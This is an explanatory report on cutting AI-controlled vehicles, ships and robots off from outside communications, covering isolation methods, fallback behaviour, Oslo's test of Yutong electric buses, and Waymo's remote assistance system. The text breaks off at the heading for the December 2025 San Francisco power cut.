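# Cutting AI-controlled vehicles, ships and robots off from outside communications: what still works and what is lost

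## What isolation means and which functions count as essential

Isolation means cutting or restricting the channels through which an AI-controlled vehicle, ship or robot exchanges signals with anything outside it. These machines usually keep several radio links open to the manufacturer, the company that operates them and the servers that deliver new software. Owners and regulators care about isolation because anyone who controls a link, including a hacker, may be able to stop or misuse the machine. This concern predates driverless cars. *Kill Switch* (2019), a report by the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog, found that the top ten car brands in the United States, which together accounted for 95% of sales, all sold internet-connected cars. It criticized the lack of any way to disconnect those cars if someone hacked a whole fleet at once.

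Whether a driverless taxi still works without outside communications depends on which functions count as part of its work. If the owner removed its modem halfway through a trip, the car would probably keep driving, because its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) are on board, as is the computer that turns their readings into steering and braking. It is harder to say what would happen at the next junction if a police officer were waving traffic through a red light, or a month later if the maker found a fault in the braking software. And if the owner learned later in the trip that the battery was overheating, there would be no way to tell the car to stop.

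### The outside channels

These machines have up to eight kinds of connection. The times in the table are approximate because they depend on the design.

| Channel | What it carries | How soon its loss is felt |
|---|---|---|
| Remote commands | Messages that make the machine act, stop or change its settings | Only when someone needs to send one |
| Remote assistance | A distant person's answer to a question, or a suggested path, while the on-board system keeps control | At the next situation the software cannot resolve, which may be minutes or days away |
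| Remote driving | A distant person's steering, braking and acceleration, with video going the other way | Within a fraction of a second |
| Over-the-air updates | New software, including security fixes | After weeks or months |
| Telemetry | Outgoing data about the machine's state and surroundings | At once in the control room, hardly at all in the driving |
| Maps and traffic data | Road layouts, closures, congestion | After minutes for traffic, days or months for maps |
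| Satellite positioning | Timing signals from which a receiver works out its position; the machine sends nothing | After seconds or minutes, depending on the other sensors |
| Short-range radio | Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, keyless entry, tyre-pressure readings | At the door, the charger or the depot |

People often use "teleoperation" to mean both remote assistance and remote driving, but isolation affects the two differently. A remote assistant gives high-level instructions, so a second's delay does little harm, and a car that only calls for assistance now and then can carry on without a link until its next call. A remote driver controls the steering wheel and brake directly, so the car cannot carry on as before if it loses the link. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a demonstration in which an operator drove a passenger car from roughly 150 km away over a private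 5G network. Messages took about 30 milliseconds on average to make the round trip. The delay was about 120 milliseconds with the software and the car's actuators included, which the researchers judged good enough for city speeds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.7 metres in that time. The delay also has to stay steady, which is why *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) bases the choice of where to drive remotely on latency, jitter (how much the delay varies) and whether there is a connection.

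The table separates the channels by purpose, but in a typical connected car the first six can all run through one mobile modem. Automotive IQ's trade article *Cellular Connectivity and the Software-Defined Vehicle* describes encrypted tunnels between the car and the manufacturer's cloud, often with a fixed network address so that the manufacturer's servers can reach the car. Someone who wants to block remote commands but keep traffic data therefore has to filter the messages inside the tunnel, because cutting the connection stops both.

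### Ways to isolate, from strictest to loosest

Removing the modem is the strictest measure. No remote command or update can then arrive over the mobile network, and no telemetry can leave over it. According to Automotive IQ, carmakers build the SIM to last ten to fifteen years and to resist tampering and removal. Removing the modem still does not create an air gap, which means having no data connection at all, wired or wireless. The car keeps its Bluetooth, its Wi-Fi and the diagnostic socket that workshops use, and any malicious code that got in earlier remains.

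A switch would do the same job reversibly. Hackaday's *Does Your Car Need an Internet Killswitch* (2019) proposed one that shuts off all wireless and cellular communication to the vehicle's systems, arguing that a car needs no internet connection to provide transport. According to the article, the owner would lose streaming radio and some other non-essential services, and remote attacks would become impossible. That seems about right for a car with a human driver, although an attacker's code already aboard could still run on a preset date. A driverless taxi would also lose remote assistance, which is a bigger loss than the radio. Automotive Fleet reported that Consumer Watchdog instead wanted a switch that physically disconnects the internet from the safety-critical systems. Later designs would keep those systems completely separate from the connected entertainment unit.

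A US patent, *Device, system, and method for cyber isolating mobility systems* (2023), describes a way to make that internal cut automatically. The design is a proposal, since a patent doesn't require a working product. It places a relay between the gateway (the on-board computer through which outside messages must pass to reach the control systems) and the controllers for the engine, the chassis and driver assistance. When those controllers detect that the car is moving or about to move, they open the relay's contacts, which physically breaks the connection. When the car stops, the contacts close, and updates and remote diagnostics can pass. Only the driving side can operate the relay. The inventors argue that firewalls and encryption stop an attack only with some probability, whereas nothing crosses an open contact.

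The design does not prevent an attacker from planting software while the car is stationary, and that software can run once the car moves, so the design also keeps firewalls and authentication. In some versions the relay isolates the networks only while it has power, so a power failure may leave them connected. Isolation also cuts the driving controllers off from satellite positioning and the mobile link. This matters little to the controllers when a human is driving, but a driverless taxi built this way would move without position fixes unless its designers put the receiver elsewhere. Remote assistance would work only while the taxi was stopped. A stuck taxi would reconnect and could receive advice, but it would lose contact when it set off again, so a stop command could not reach it while it was moving.

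A one-way link lets a little more through. It uses hardware that can carry a signal in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. If the link runs outward, the owner can monitor the machine in detail through its telemetry, but no commands, updates or answers from a remote assistant can reach it. A mobile modem has to receive signals to join a network, so the one-way hardware must sit between the modem and the control systems. The encrypted tunnels in Automotive IQ's account also need two-way communication, so equipment on the modem's side must handle the encryption.

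Any looser arrangement is gating, in which the channel stays open but something controls what passes, when, and on whose approval. A gateway can check each message against a list, letting through a traffic report but blocking an order to the brakes. It can also delay messages, and delayed updates of this kind came up in Oslo's test of its electric buses. A delay gives the operator time to inspect new software, but it also delays urgent security fixes, and a harmful update may still pass inspection. Beau Woods, a security researcher at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommended removing capabilities that a car needs in neither normal nor emergency operation (makers often leave debugging tools in vehicles on the road) and isolating the parts on which safety depends. But he also wanted makers to keep sending secure updates, because replacing hardware costs more. This amounts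 to recommending gating over full isolation, which seems sound for a machine whose software will need repairs for fifteen years.

The loosest arrangement leaves every channel open but accepts a command only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature or a person at the machine approves it. A signature proves that the sender holds a certain key, so it keeps out impostors but doesn't stop a manufacturer from misusing its own key, or a government from forcing it to. An owner worried about the manufacturer needs a second key, and software that rejects any command lacking the owner's signature. Local approval is simpler and works well on a bus with a driver, but an empty taxi has nobody aboard to give it.

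### Essential functions and island mode

The most developed vocabulary for describing how much a machine can safely lose comes from industry. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CENELEC, a European standards body, adopted the part on system requirements without changes as *Industrial communication networks* (2019). According to its introduction, protecting a plant against attackers should never put its essential services at risk, and emergency procedures count among these. Office security, as companies often install it, can do exactly that. Office security mostly protects information, while a plant has to keep running, even in a reduced state, and respond in time. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in a payroll department, but it could be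 dangerous if it kept an operator from shutting a valve.

This principle is in the standard's introduction and is worded with "should", which in standards of this kind marks a recommendation. A later clause, headed "Support of essential functions", covers the subject among the constraints common to all control systems. The introduction also allows a security action to interrupt a non-essential function temporarily in some cases, and gives engineering support as an example of a function that a facility might class as non-essential. A risk assessment therefore has to begin by sorting functions into essential and non-essential. For a vehicle, this sorting has to be done before anyone can judge whether cutting a channel is acceptable.

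In the IEC 62443 series, an essential function is one that the machine needs to keep people and the environment safe and the equipment available for its task. In the blog post *Terminology in IEC 62443*, Huehn, who develops safety-related products, complains that discussions keep confusing this with the function the customer buys the product for. The safety half of the definition is fairly clear. His example is an emergency stop, which a panicked person must be able to use without typing in a password. The availability half is not clear at all. Every owner wants the product to be available, and Huehn doubts that this alone makes its basic function essential. A draft revision refers to high-value equipment, such as steam turbines. He suspects that essential functions are rarer than many people believe, but says he is very uncertain.

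On his narrower reading, the taxi's brakes and enough steering to reach the roadside are essential, but delivering the passenger to the right address may not be. On the broader reading, a taxi that cannot finish its trip has lost an essential function. Much of the disagreement over whether a machine "survives" isolation arises because people use different readings and seldom say which one.

The same series uses the term island mode for a setting in which a control system blocks all traffic across its boundary and runs alone. It is an optional strengthening of the requirement to protect the boundary of a zone, meaning a group of systems with shared security needs. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, a checklist from an open-source project that maintains a version of Linux for industrial equipment, lists it between two related measures. "Deny all, permit by exception" lets through only traffic on an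 approved list, and "fail close" shuts the boundary if the protection itself fails. According to the checklist, the operating system does not supply island mode, and the application needs to support it. This is to be expected, because the hard part is making sure that everything the system needs is inside the boundary. A robot whose route planner runs on a distant server can enter island mode in a few milliseconds, but it will then stop moving because it can't reach the planner. International rules for ships now contain similar requirements.

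*Implement safety-critical isolation using safety island architecture*, a tutorial from the British chip designer Arm, describes a "safety island", a separate processor inside the vehicle that monitors the main computer and can slow and stop the vehicle if the main computer fails. Despite the similar name, it differs from island mode because it protects against failures inside the vehicle, not the loss of outside links. A car with its links cut may well depend on it, however.

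### Stopping safely and carrying on

The Arm tutorial distinguishes fail-safe from fail-operational systems. After a fault, a fail-safe system enters a restricted state, for example by limiting its speed or handing over to manual control. A fail-operational system keeps working, as aircraft systems must. Losing a link can lead to either response, depending on the design.

When cut off, road vehicles mostly stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the predefined fallback state a vehicle enters when it cannot continue normally. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the car slows, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights, on the reasoning that less movement means less risk. The paper points out that this also assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, and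 it collects cases in which stopping went badly. In 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped at the same moment in the traffic lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach district and could not clear the road. In 2026 a driverless car reportedly stopped in the roadway near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away by hand. The paper draws on press reports and public records, so it is good evidence that such blockages happen but does not show how often.

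Stopping carries a risk too. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines vehicles that brake automatically when a remote driver's connection drops. A driver following closely sees no reason for the sudden braking and may hit the vehicle from behind. Gentler braking would lower that risk, but the vehicle would travel further with nobody steering it. The fallback therefore needs as much design work as the connection, and a car that can steer itself to the kerb handles a lost connection much better than one that can only brake in a straight line.

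A stopped car is safe in most places, but a ship that stops its engines keeps moving with the wind and current and can drift onto rocks or into a shipping lane. It can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. A flying drone cannot safely shut down in the air, and a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over. These machines must keep some functions running in their fallback state until help comes.

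Which functions are essential depends on the fallback state. A car needs brakes, some steering and a few seconds of sensing to reach its fallback state. A ship may need hours of propulsion, steering, positioning and lookout for other vessels. Losing satellite positioning hardly affects a car that is pulling over, but it could put a ship in fog near a coast in serious trouble.

### The owner's stop command

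An owner who blocks remote commands also blocks their own stop command, because it travels over the same radio channel as an intruder's commands. This hardly matters in a car with a driver, who can use the brake pedal. In an empty taxi or a crewless boat, however, the remote stop may be the only emergency stop. Under IEC 62443, security measures should not interfere with emergency procedures, so blocking remote commands may go against the standard in these vehicles even though it is plainly good security in others.

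Letting all stop commands through while blocking everything else is risky, because a stop is quite likely what a hostile party would send. Halting a thousand taxis together at rush hour would be a successful attack, even if nobody had touched the steering. A better filter accepts only stops that carry the owner's signature. This works as long as the software that checks the signature is trustworthy, and in most machines the manufacturer wrote that software. Huehn's point about passwords applies here too. Signing has to take no effort from the person pressing the button, and an expired certificate must not disable the stop.

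Another approach is for the control room to send a heartbeat signal, a regular message whose absence means that the link or the sender has failed, and for the machine to stop when the heartbeat does. The owner can then halt the machine by no longer sending the signal, even if an intruder has cut the link. But anyone with a radio jammer can also halt it, and every network fault will. If the designers instead let the machine carry on when the link is lost, jamming achieves little, but a malfunctioning machine can then keep running with nobody able to halt it. Compromises, such as carrying on for ten minutes and then stopping, shift the risk between the two cases but do not remove it.

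A stop that works only at close range, such as a button on the bodywork or a hand-held transmitter, avoids most of the risk of attack because an attacker would have to be there in person. It is probably the best option for a warehouse robot or a bus, but it doesn't help with a boat 200 km offshore.

### How often a missing link matters

Some invented figures show how much depends on the frequency with which a machine needs its link. Suppose the link is down 0.1% of the time, which comes to just under nine hours a year. Treat each trip as having one moment at which the link is either up or down. A vehicle that needs the link on every trip then fails on 1 trip in 1,000. A vehicle that needs it on only 2% of trips, say because it calls a remote assistant when it meets something odd, fails when both things happen at once:

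0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 1 trip in 50,000.

On these figures, a vehicle that needs help on one trip in fifty, rather than on every trip, fails one-fiftieth as often with the same network. A fleet of 1,000 cars making 20 trips each per day would have about two failures every five days, at scattered times and places, which a tow truck could handle.

The multiplication is valid only if the link's failures are unrelated to the need for help, and often they are related. A storm or a power cut can knock out mobile masts and traffic lights together, and a driverless car is likely to call for assistance at a junction where the lights are out. The second number should be the chance that the link is down *when the vehicle needs it*, which may be far higher than the yearly average of 0.1%.

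Keep the link down for 0.1% of the time as before, but let half of that downtime fall in city-wide emergencies during which 60% of trips need help. The other half falls on ordinary days, with the usual 2%. The failure rate becomes

(0.0005 × 0.60) + (0.0005 × 0.02) = 0.00031,

or about 1 trip in 3,200. That is more than fifteen times worse than the first estimate, even though the network's yearly record is the same and the average need for help has barely moved.

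The average also doesn't show when the stops happen. If 1,000 cars are on the road when such an emergency takes the link down, about 600 stop within the same hour or so, many at junctions, while fire engines are trying to get through. Even if the link held, the remote assistants would face thirty times their usual number of calls. A backup link helps only if it survives the same event, and two modems that rely on masts with the same power supply will both lose their connection when that supply fails.

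## Oslo's test of cutting electric buses off from their manufacturer

A city bus with a driver needs its outside link far less often than a driverless taxi does, so it should be one of the easier machines to isolate. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, tested this on two electric buses in August 2025. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese company that sells more buses than any other in the world, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter published its results at the end of October, which soon prompted reviews in Britain and Denmark.

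### What the testers found

The test, known as "Lion Cage", took place inside a mountain at Sandvika, just outside Oslo, where the rock blocks radio signals, so neither the manufacturer nor anyone else could communicate with the buses. A photograph in Newsday shows the Yutong bus there on 14 August 2025. Bus-News names two experts who supported the work: Tor Indstøy, who handles risk management and threat intelligence at the telecoms group Telenor, and Arild Tjomsland, a special adviser at the University of South-Eastern Norway.

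Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes two scenarios the team examined. In the first, someone spies through the bus's cameras. In the second, the supplier uses its access for updates and diagnostics to affect how the bus runs.

The cameras turned out to have no internet connection, so they cannot send pictures to anyone. This answers only part of the surveillance question, because a connected bus also sends out telemetry. *ITS Norway mener* (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026), an opinion piece from Norway's association for intelligent transport, lists position and the status of on-board systems as typical data. It adds that vehicles could also collect sound, the names of Wi-Fi networks and the identity numbers of phones.

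In the second scenario, Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop its bus or make it unusable, a finding that made headlines. The bus can receive over-the-air updates, and the manufacturer can reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. The testers also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform whose customers include Yutong, which suggests that the manufacturer may not have been the only potential threat. Ruter gave no details about the vulnerabilities but said that the platform's provider had fixed them.

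Ruter's account describes no attempt to stop the bus over the mobile network. Some news reports were less careful. *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune, opens by saying that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off. Ruter later clarified that it had identified a theoretical risk and had recorded no incidents. The same story reports that nobody can operate the buses remotely, so the danger is that a bus could be disabled, not that an outsider could drive it. Industrial standards would call this a threat to availability, since the driver would still have the steering and brakes. Losing one bus would be an ordinary breakdown, but losing several hundred during an evacuation would be a serious problem.

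This bus was easy to isolate because its systems had little integration with one another and only one route connected its critical functions to the outside world. Cutting that route should shut out the manufacturer without disturbing anything the driver uses. Isolation would be much harder on a bus with several modems, or one whose battery controller, driver-assistance computer and passenger screens all exchanged data, because every extra route would have to be cut too, and any of those cuts might break something.

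### Cutting, delaying and filtering

Ruter and its advisers have discussed three remedies for the Yutong bus. The VDL bus, which has no wireless updates, is a fourth option.

| Measure | What it preserves | What it gives up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the communication unit or removing its SIM card | Driving, with the driver in control | Wireless updates, remote diagnostics, heating or cooling the bus remotely before service | Tests due in autumn 2026 |
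| Delaying and inspecting incoming signals | The connected services, with updates arriving late | Speed, including for urgent fixes | Ruter said in 2025 that it was introducing this |
| A firewall on the bus | Diagnostics and approved updates | Whatever the rules block | In development in 2025 |
| A bus without wireless updates, such as the VDL | Driving, and updates by cable | Quick updates to the whole fleet | Already in service |

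Removing the SIM card is the simplest of these options, but Breivik and Tjomsland, the second of whom supported Ruter's test, have since written that the test never demonstrated it. Many people seem to believe that it did, and Bus-News describes the card as the single access point and says that taking it out immediately cuts the connection. According to Breivik and Tjomsland, the testers only suggested that Ruter could isolate or disconnect the communication module containing the card. Tests of this are due in autumn 2026, and they already say that it is "not so simple".

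Their main reason is that the vehicle's other wireless links stay open. A manufacturer could also build in an electronic SIM, a tiny chip that does the card's job and that an owner might never find. This seems to conflict with Ruter's statement that there is only one way out of the bus. Both could be true if the testers found one route to the *critical* functions of this bus, while Breivik and Tjomsland are writing about connected vehicles in general. An owner who relies on pulling the card has to trust that there is no second SIM, or pay someone to look for one.

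Delaying signals to the bus preserves more of its functions than cutting them off. Ruter said that it could hold back updates and examine them before they reach the bus. Holding them back is straightforward, but inspecting them is harder because the manufacturer encrypts the update process and has intellectual property rights over it. Breivik and Tjomsland say that Norwegian operators have no open access to its contents. An operator without the encryption key could install each update on one bus, perhaps back inside the mountain, and watch it for a week before releasing the update to the rest. This would catch an obvious fault but would probably miss malicious code set to activate on a certain date.

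A firewall could let diagnostics out while blocking commands to the battery system. It would need to sit behind the communication unit, where the messages are no longer encrypted, and someone would have to write the list of permitted messages. Yutong knows best which messages the battery controller needs, so an operator who distrusts Yutong must either rely on its help or work out the list by experiment. Because there is little integration between the systems, the list may be short enough to make this realistic.

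### What disconnection costs

*Norway Disables SIM Modules in Chinese E‑Buses After Remote Access Test*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, claims that Ruter removed the SIM cards from affected buses, which disabled satellite positioning, passenger information and communications. This is unconfirmed, and Ruter's own report mentions neither the removal nor the losses. Tjomsland also describes SIM removal as something still to test, which would be odd if Ruter had already done it across the fleet. A social-media post reproduced in Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* likewise claims that all the cards were removed, but its claim that Yutong could remotely "detonate" its buses makes the post seem unreliable.

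The claimed losses are plausible. A satellite receiver can find a bus's position without a SIM card, but the bus needs a data link to send that position to the control room and the passengers' app. Removing Yutong's card would break these services only if they use Yutong's modem rather than a separate one that the operator installed.

Finland offers better evidence. Johanna Wallin, transport director of the Helsinki region's transport authority HSL, told MTV Uutiset in *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* that some of the companies that own Yutong buses had already cut their connections, and that the importer had issued guidance on the subject. She said that disconnecting the buses meant losing remote diagnostics and could affect warranty repairs. She did not mention any bus failing to run. About half of HSL's buses are electric and about half of those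 are Yutongs, so Yutongs make up roughly a quarter of the fleet. Her account is second-hand and brief, but her contractors have actually disconnected buses.

Losing remote diagnostics could prove expensive if it weakens the operator's warranty claims. The diagnostics let the manufacturer notice a weak battery cell before the bus breaks down, and they give both sides a record of how the operator treated the battery. Without that record, the manufacturer can more easily dispute a claim. Batteries are among the most expensive parts of an electric bus, so an operator would do well to agree in writing on how warranty claims will be handled before disconnecting anything.

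The other drawback is that updates must be done by hand. Møller's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that every software change on the VDL bus requires a physical connection. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of the 1,401 buses in Ruter's fleet were Chinese-made in August 2026. If a technician needed one hour per bus (an invented figure), one update to all 305 would take 305 hours, or about eight weeks of work for one person. Four updates a year would take 1,220 hours, which is most of a full-time job. A large operator could afford the wages, but taking buses out of service may cost more, unless the technician can work at night while they charge.

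Disconnecting the buses also delays software fixes. With one technician, the last bus gets a fix two months after the first. This delay matters less for security holes, because an attacker can't reach a disconnected bus over the mobile network. But a fault in the charging or braking software is just as dangerous on a disconnected bus as on a connected one. Four technicians would cut the wait to about two weeks, which an operator could accept for most faults but not for one that might start a fire.

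An operator that updates its buses by cable still has to trust the manufacturer. The new software comes from Yutong, and a technician with a laptop can install a harmful update as easily as a good one. But the operator controls when updates are installed, and the manufacturer can no longer send a command whenever it chooses.

### Yutong's reply

According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), Yutong said it was technically impossible to control or deactivate its European buses from China, because no physical link exists between the bus's communication unit and the steering, propulsion or brakes. The company said wireless updates cover only comfort functions, user interfaces and diagnostic software, and need the operator's explicit approval. It also said it keeps its European data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

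Much of this does not address Ruter's concern, which was about the battery and power supply. Ruter never claimed that Yutong could steer or brake the bus, but a bus without power cannot drive, even if nobody can control its accelerator remotely. The two accounts do conflict on deactivation. A third party could settle this by tracing the wiring from the communication unit and trying to cut the bus's power through that unit, ideally with engineers from both sides watching.

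The promise about customer approval is weaker than the claim about wiring because it relies on Yutong's own software to block unapproved updates. MTV Uutiset asked Yutong whether it would disobey a Chinese government order to disable buses. The company replied that it is a listed private business that operates independently and isn't under government control, which doesn't answer the question.

Yutong and Pelican, its British importer, said that worried customers could switch off power to the connected device or remove the SIM card without affecting the vehicle's normal operation, according to Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*. This is a manufacturer's assurance rather than a test result, but Yutong would find it hard to blame a later breakdown on an operator who had followed its advice. "Normal operation" may well mean only driving, in which case a disconnected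 bus could still lose diagnostics or passenger information.

Nahverkehrs-praxis, a German trade magazine, also criticized the choice of buses. It argued that Ruter should have tested a modern European bus, because comparing a new Yutong with an older VDL that has no online functions made the Chinese bus look unusual. The criticism is fair, since a test of a connected bus against an unconnected one can't show whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones of the same age. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also has wireless updates.

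### Reviews in Britain, Denmark and Norway

In Britain, the Department for Transport and the National Cyber Security Centre began investigating the buses in November 2025. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute for international studies, says the inquiry ended on 3 January 2026 and agreed with Ruter that remote disabling is technically possible. That date looks wrong, because on 11 March 2026 the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that officials were still investigating and that the Transport Secretary would update the Transport Committee once the work was complete (Lightwood 2026, *Buses*). RSIS may have relied on press stories from early January such as Chapman (2026), *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'*, which reported officials' opinion that China could shut the buses down, rather than a finding of the inquiry.

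Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, was reviewing its risk assessments for hacking, espionage and the disabling of buses. It had 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong. The national civil protection agency also opened an investigation. It knew of no case in which anyone had shut down a bus remotely, but it said that connected cameras, positioning systems and sensors could be weak points. The accounts of these reviews date from November 2025, when the work had only begun, and contain no technical results from Denmark.

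Movia insisted that the problem was not specific to Chinese buses, but reports quote it differently. In its email to the Associated Press, Movia said the problem affects all vehicles with "these kind of electronics built in". Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* quotes the phrase as "Chinese electronics built in". The first wording would cover almost any new bus, and perhaps the second would too, since Wallin says that every electric bus contains Chinese components.

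Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) reached a similar view after its own risk assessment. It issued a consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, in August 2026, just over a year after the test in the mountain. The ministry says the vulnerabilities can affect all modern buses, whatever their fuel or country of origin. It considers a direct Chinese cyberattack through Chinese vehicle brands unlikely, but does not rule out digital attacks on the bus fleet. It also says too little is known to judge whether technical changes to isolate the buses are possible or sensible.

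The ministry therefore proposes to advise counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway cooperates on security, and to spread orders among manufacturers. Buyers could depart from the rule that new city buses must have zero emissions where security required it. Norway's road authority expects that, without such measures, buses from countries outside that cooperation will make up about 60% of the fleet by 2033. The ministry wants to spread orders whatever the technical studies find. This makes sense, because a firewall would not help if a manufacturer stopped supplying spare parts.

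### Whether automation will make isolation harder

Alongside its results, Ruter compared today's buses to a car from 2016 and warned that the risk would grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy, unless operators and governments act first. Its chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, said the time to act was limited because the next generation of buses will be more closely integrated, making firewalls harder to build in.

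The test gives this only weak support, because Ruter examined no highly integrated bus and two vehicles of different makes and ages do not establish a trend. The engineering argument is stronger. Automatic braking needs quick data from the cameras, radar and wheels, and it has to control the brakes. A firewall between these systems must pass every signal without delay or error, and a mistake in its rules could cause a crash instead of a missing diagnostic report. Breivik and Tjomsland give the example of a speed limiter that uses satellite positioning. If the operator blocks the satellite signal, the limiter stops working properly, but if the signal gets through, something outside the bus can influence its speed.

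Integration makes it harder to filter messages inside a bus, but it need not make it harder to cut the bus off from outside communications. A heavily integrated bus can still have a single modem that an operator can unplug, provided the buyer asks for one and the manufacturer designs the bus to run without it. Disconnection causes a greater loss as automation increases, because a driverless bus has nobody to take over when it cannot reach a remote assistant.

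Ruter will face this question itself, because it has a self-driving Volkswagen ID. Buzz, which it exhibited in the town of Arendal in August 2026 (pictured in Viseth, 2026, *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*). The tests planned for the autumn involve buses with drivers, so even a complete success would provide little evidence of whether the van could finish its route with the modem unplugged.

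## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has claimed for years that its cars do not need a constant connection. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested part of that claim. The cars could still detect their surroundings, steer and brake, but many stood at junctions with dead traffic lights, waiting for a response from a remote worker.

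### The claim and the case for a disconnected car

In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told the Financial Times that its cars resisted hacking by operating mostly offline. According to Gardner Business Media, they would go online only briefly, for things such as traffic updates. Waymo's later claims are more modest. On its security page, Waymo says that the steering, braking and other controls, the on-board maps and the computer that determines the car's movements are "designed to be isolated from outside communication", and that the cars do not rely on a constant connection to operate safely. An earlier version, Waymo's *Cybersecurity*, said simply that the controls "are isolated".

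Neither version describes a test. In Waymo's description, the car's own software controls what reaches the driving computer from outside. "Isolated" can't mean that nothing does, because a remote assistant's advice has to get there to be of any use.

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about driverless cars, argued for a stricter design in *The "disconnected car" is the right security plan for robocars* on his blog, 4brad. The car's driving system would still exchange signed messages with its own company's servers, but never directly with other cars, traffic lights or the passenger's phone. It could send information to the passenger's screen over a one-way stream. The car would drive to a depot for most software updates, so that nobody could secretly update the whole fleet there. Templeton mainly feared that a foreign intelligence agency with spies in the software team might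 order large numbers of cars to cause mayhem or shut down. He therefore argued that the car should be protected even against its own headquarters, and that in theory not even the chief executive should be able to compromise it.

A reader objected that this went too far, since firewalls and signed software could give very good security with less trouble. Templeton replied that he had weighed the benefit of each connection and chosen a gap where the benefit was small or available another way. That test seems sensible, and remote assistance might well justify a connection under it. But his plan doesn't mention a person who answers the car's questions, although his channel to headquarters could carry the answers.

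In Intel's *Missteps in Securing Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the security specialist Matt Rosenquist objected more sharply to Krafcik's version, arguing that an attacker will wait until the car reconnects. He compared a mostly offline car to a village with a wall around half of it, which bandits can walk around.

Rosenquist is right about malicious software, because a car can pick it up in a few minutes online and run it later. His objection applies less to attacks that need a live link, such as ordering a fleet to stop at a moment the attacker chooses. If the cars connect at different times, the company may notice the first infected ones before the rest pick up the software. The objection hardly affects Templeton's design, which restricts what data may pass as well as when.

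Krafcik's claim had another weakness. He said the cars communicate with the outside world "only when they need to", but how often they need to depends on what is happening in the streets.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give the truck information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely. Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement in more detail.

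When the car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request. It may also do this as an extra check when it could proceed confidently. The company's system passes the request to an available assistant trained for that type of question. Assistants wait in a shared pool, not assigned to particular cars, and return to it after each request. The assistant sends back information or a suggested path, such as one around an obstacle. The car's software compares this with what the sensors detect and can use, delay or reject it. In one example from Waymo, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested path.

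While a request is open, the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. At dark traffic lights, however, cars that are unsure about the junction "wait until their requests are addressed", Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car blocks the road while it waits, even though its software is still in control.

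Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of assistants on duty at about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds to or from the overseas ones. The whole exchange, including the assistant's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. These figures date from February 2026 and cover six cities, so they don't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco in December 2025.

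Outsiders also cannot work out how busy the assistants are. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. Its remote assistants can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training. Tesla said in its reply that its staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the companies make too much of the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant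 together are acceptably safe.

A case in Markey's report supports him. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car's own checks evidently don't catch every wrong answer, and might not catch a malicious one.

Waymo says a car that loses contact with the assistants can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. This narrows the claim that the cars don't need a constant connection "to operate safely". Waymo doesn't claim that a car cut off all day could keep working as a taxi, and in some places that might also break rules requiring operators to stay in contact with their vehicles.

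### What happened on 20 December

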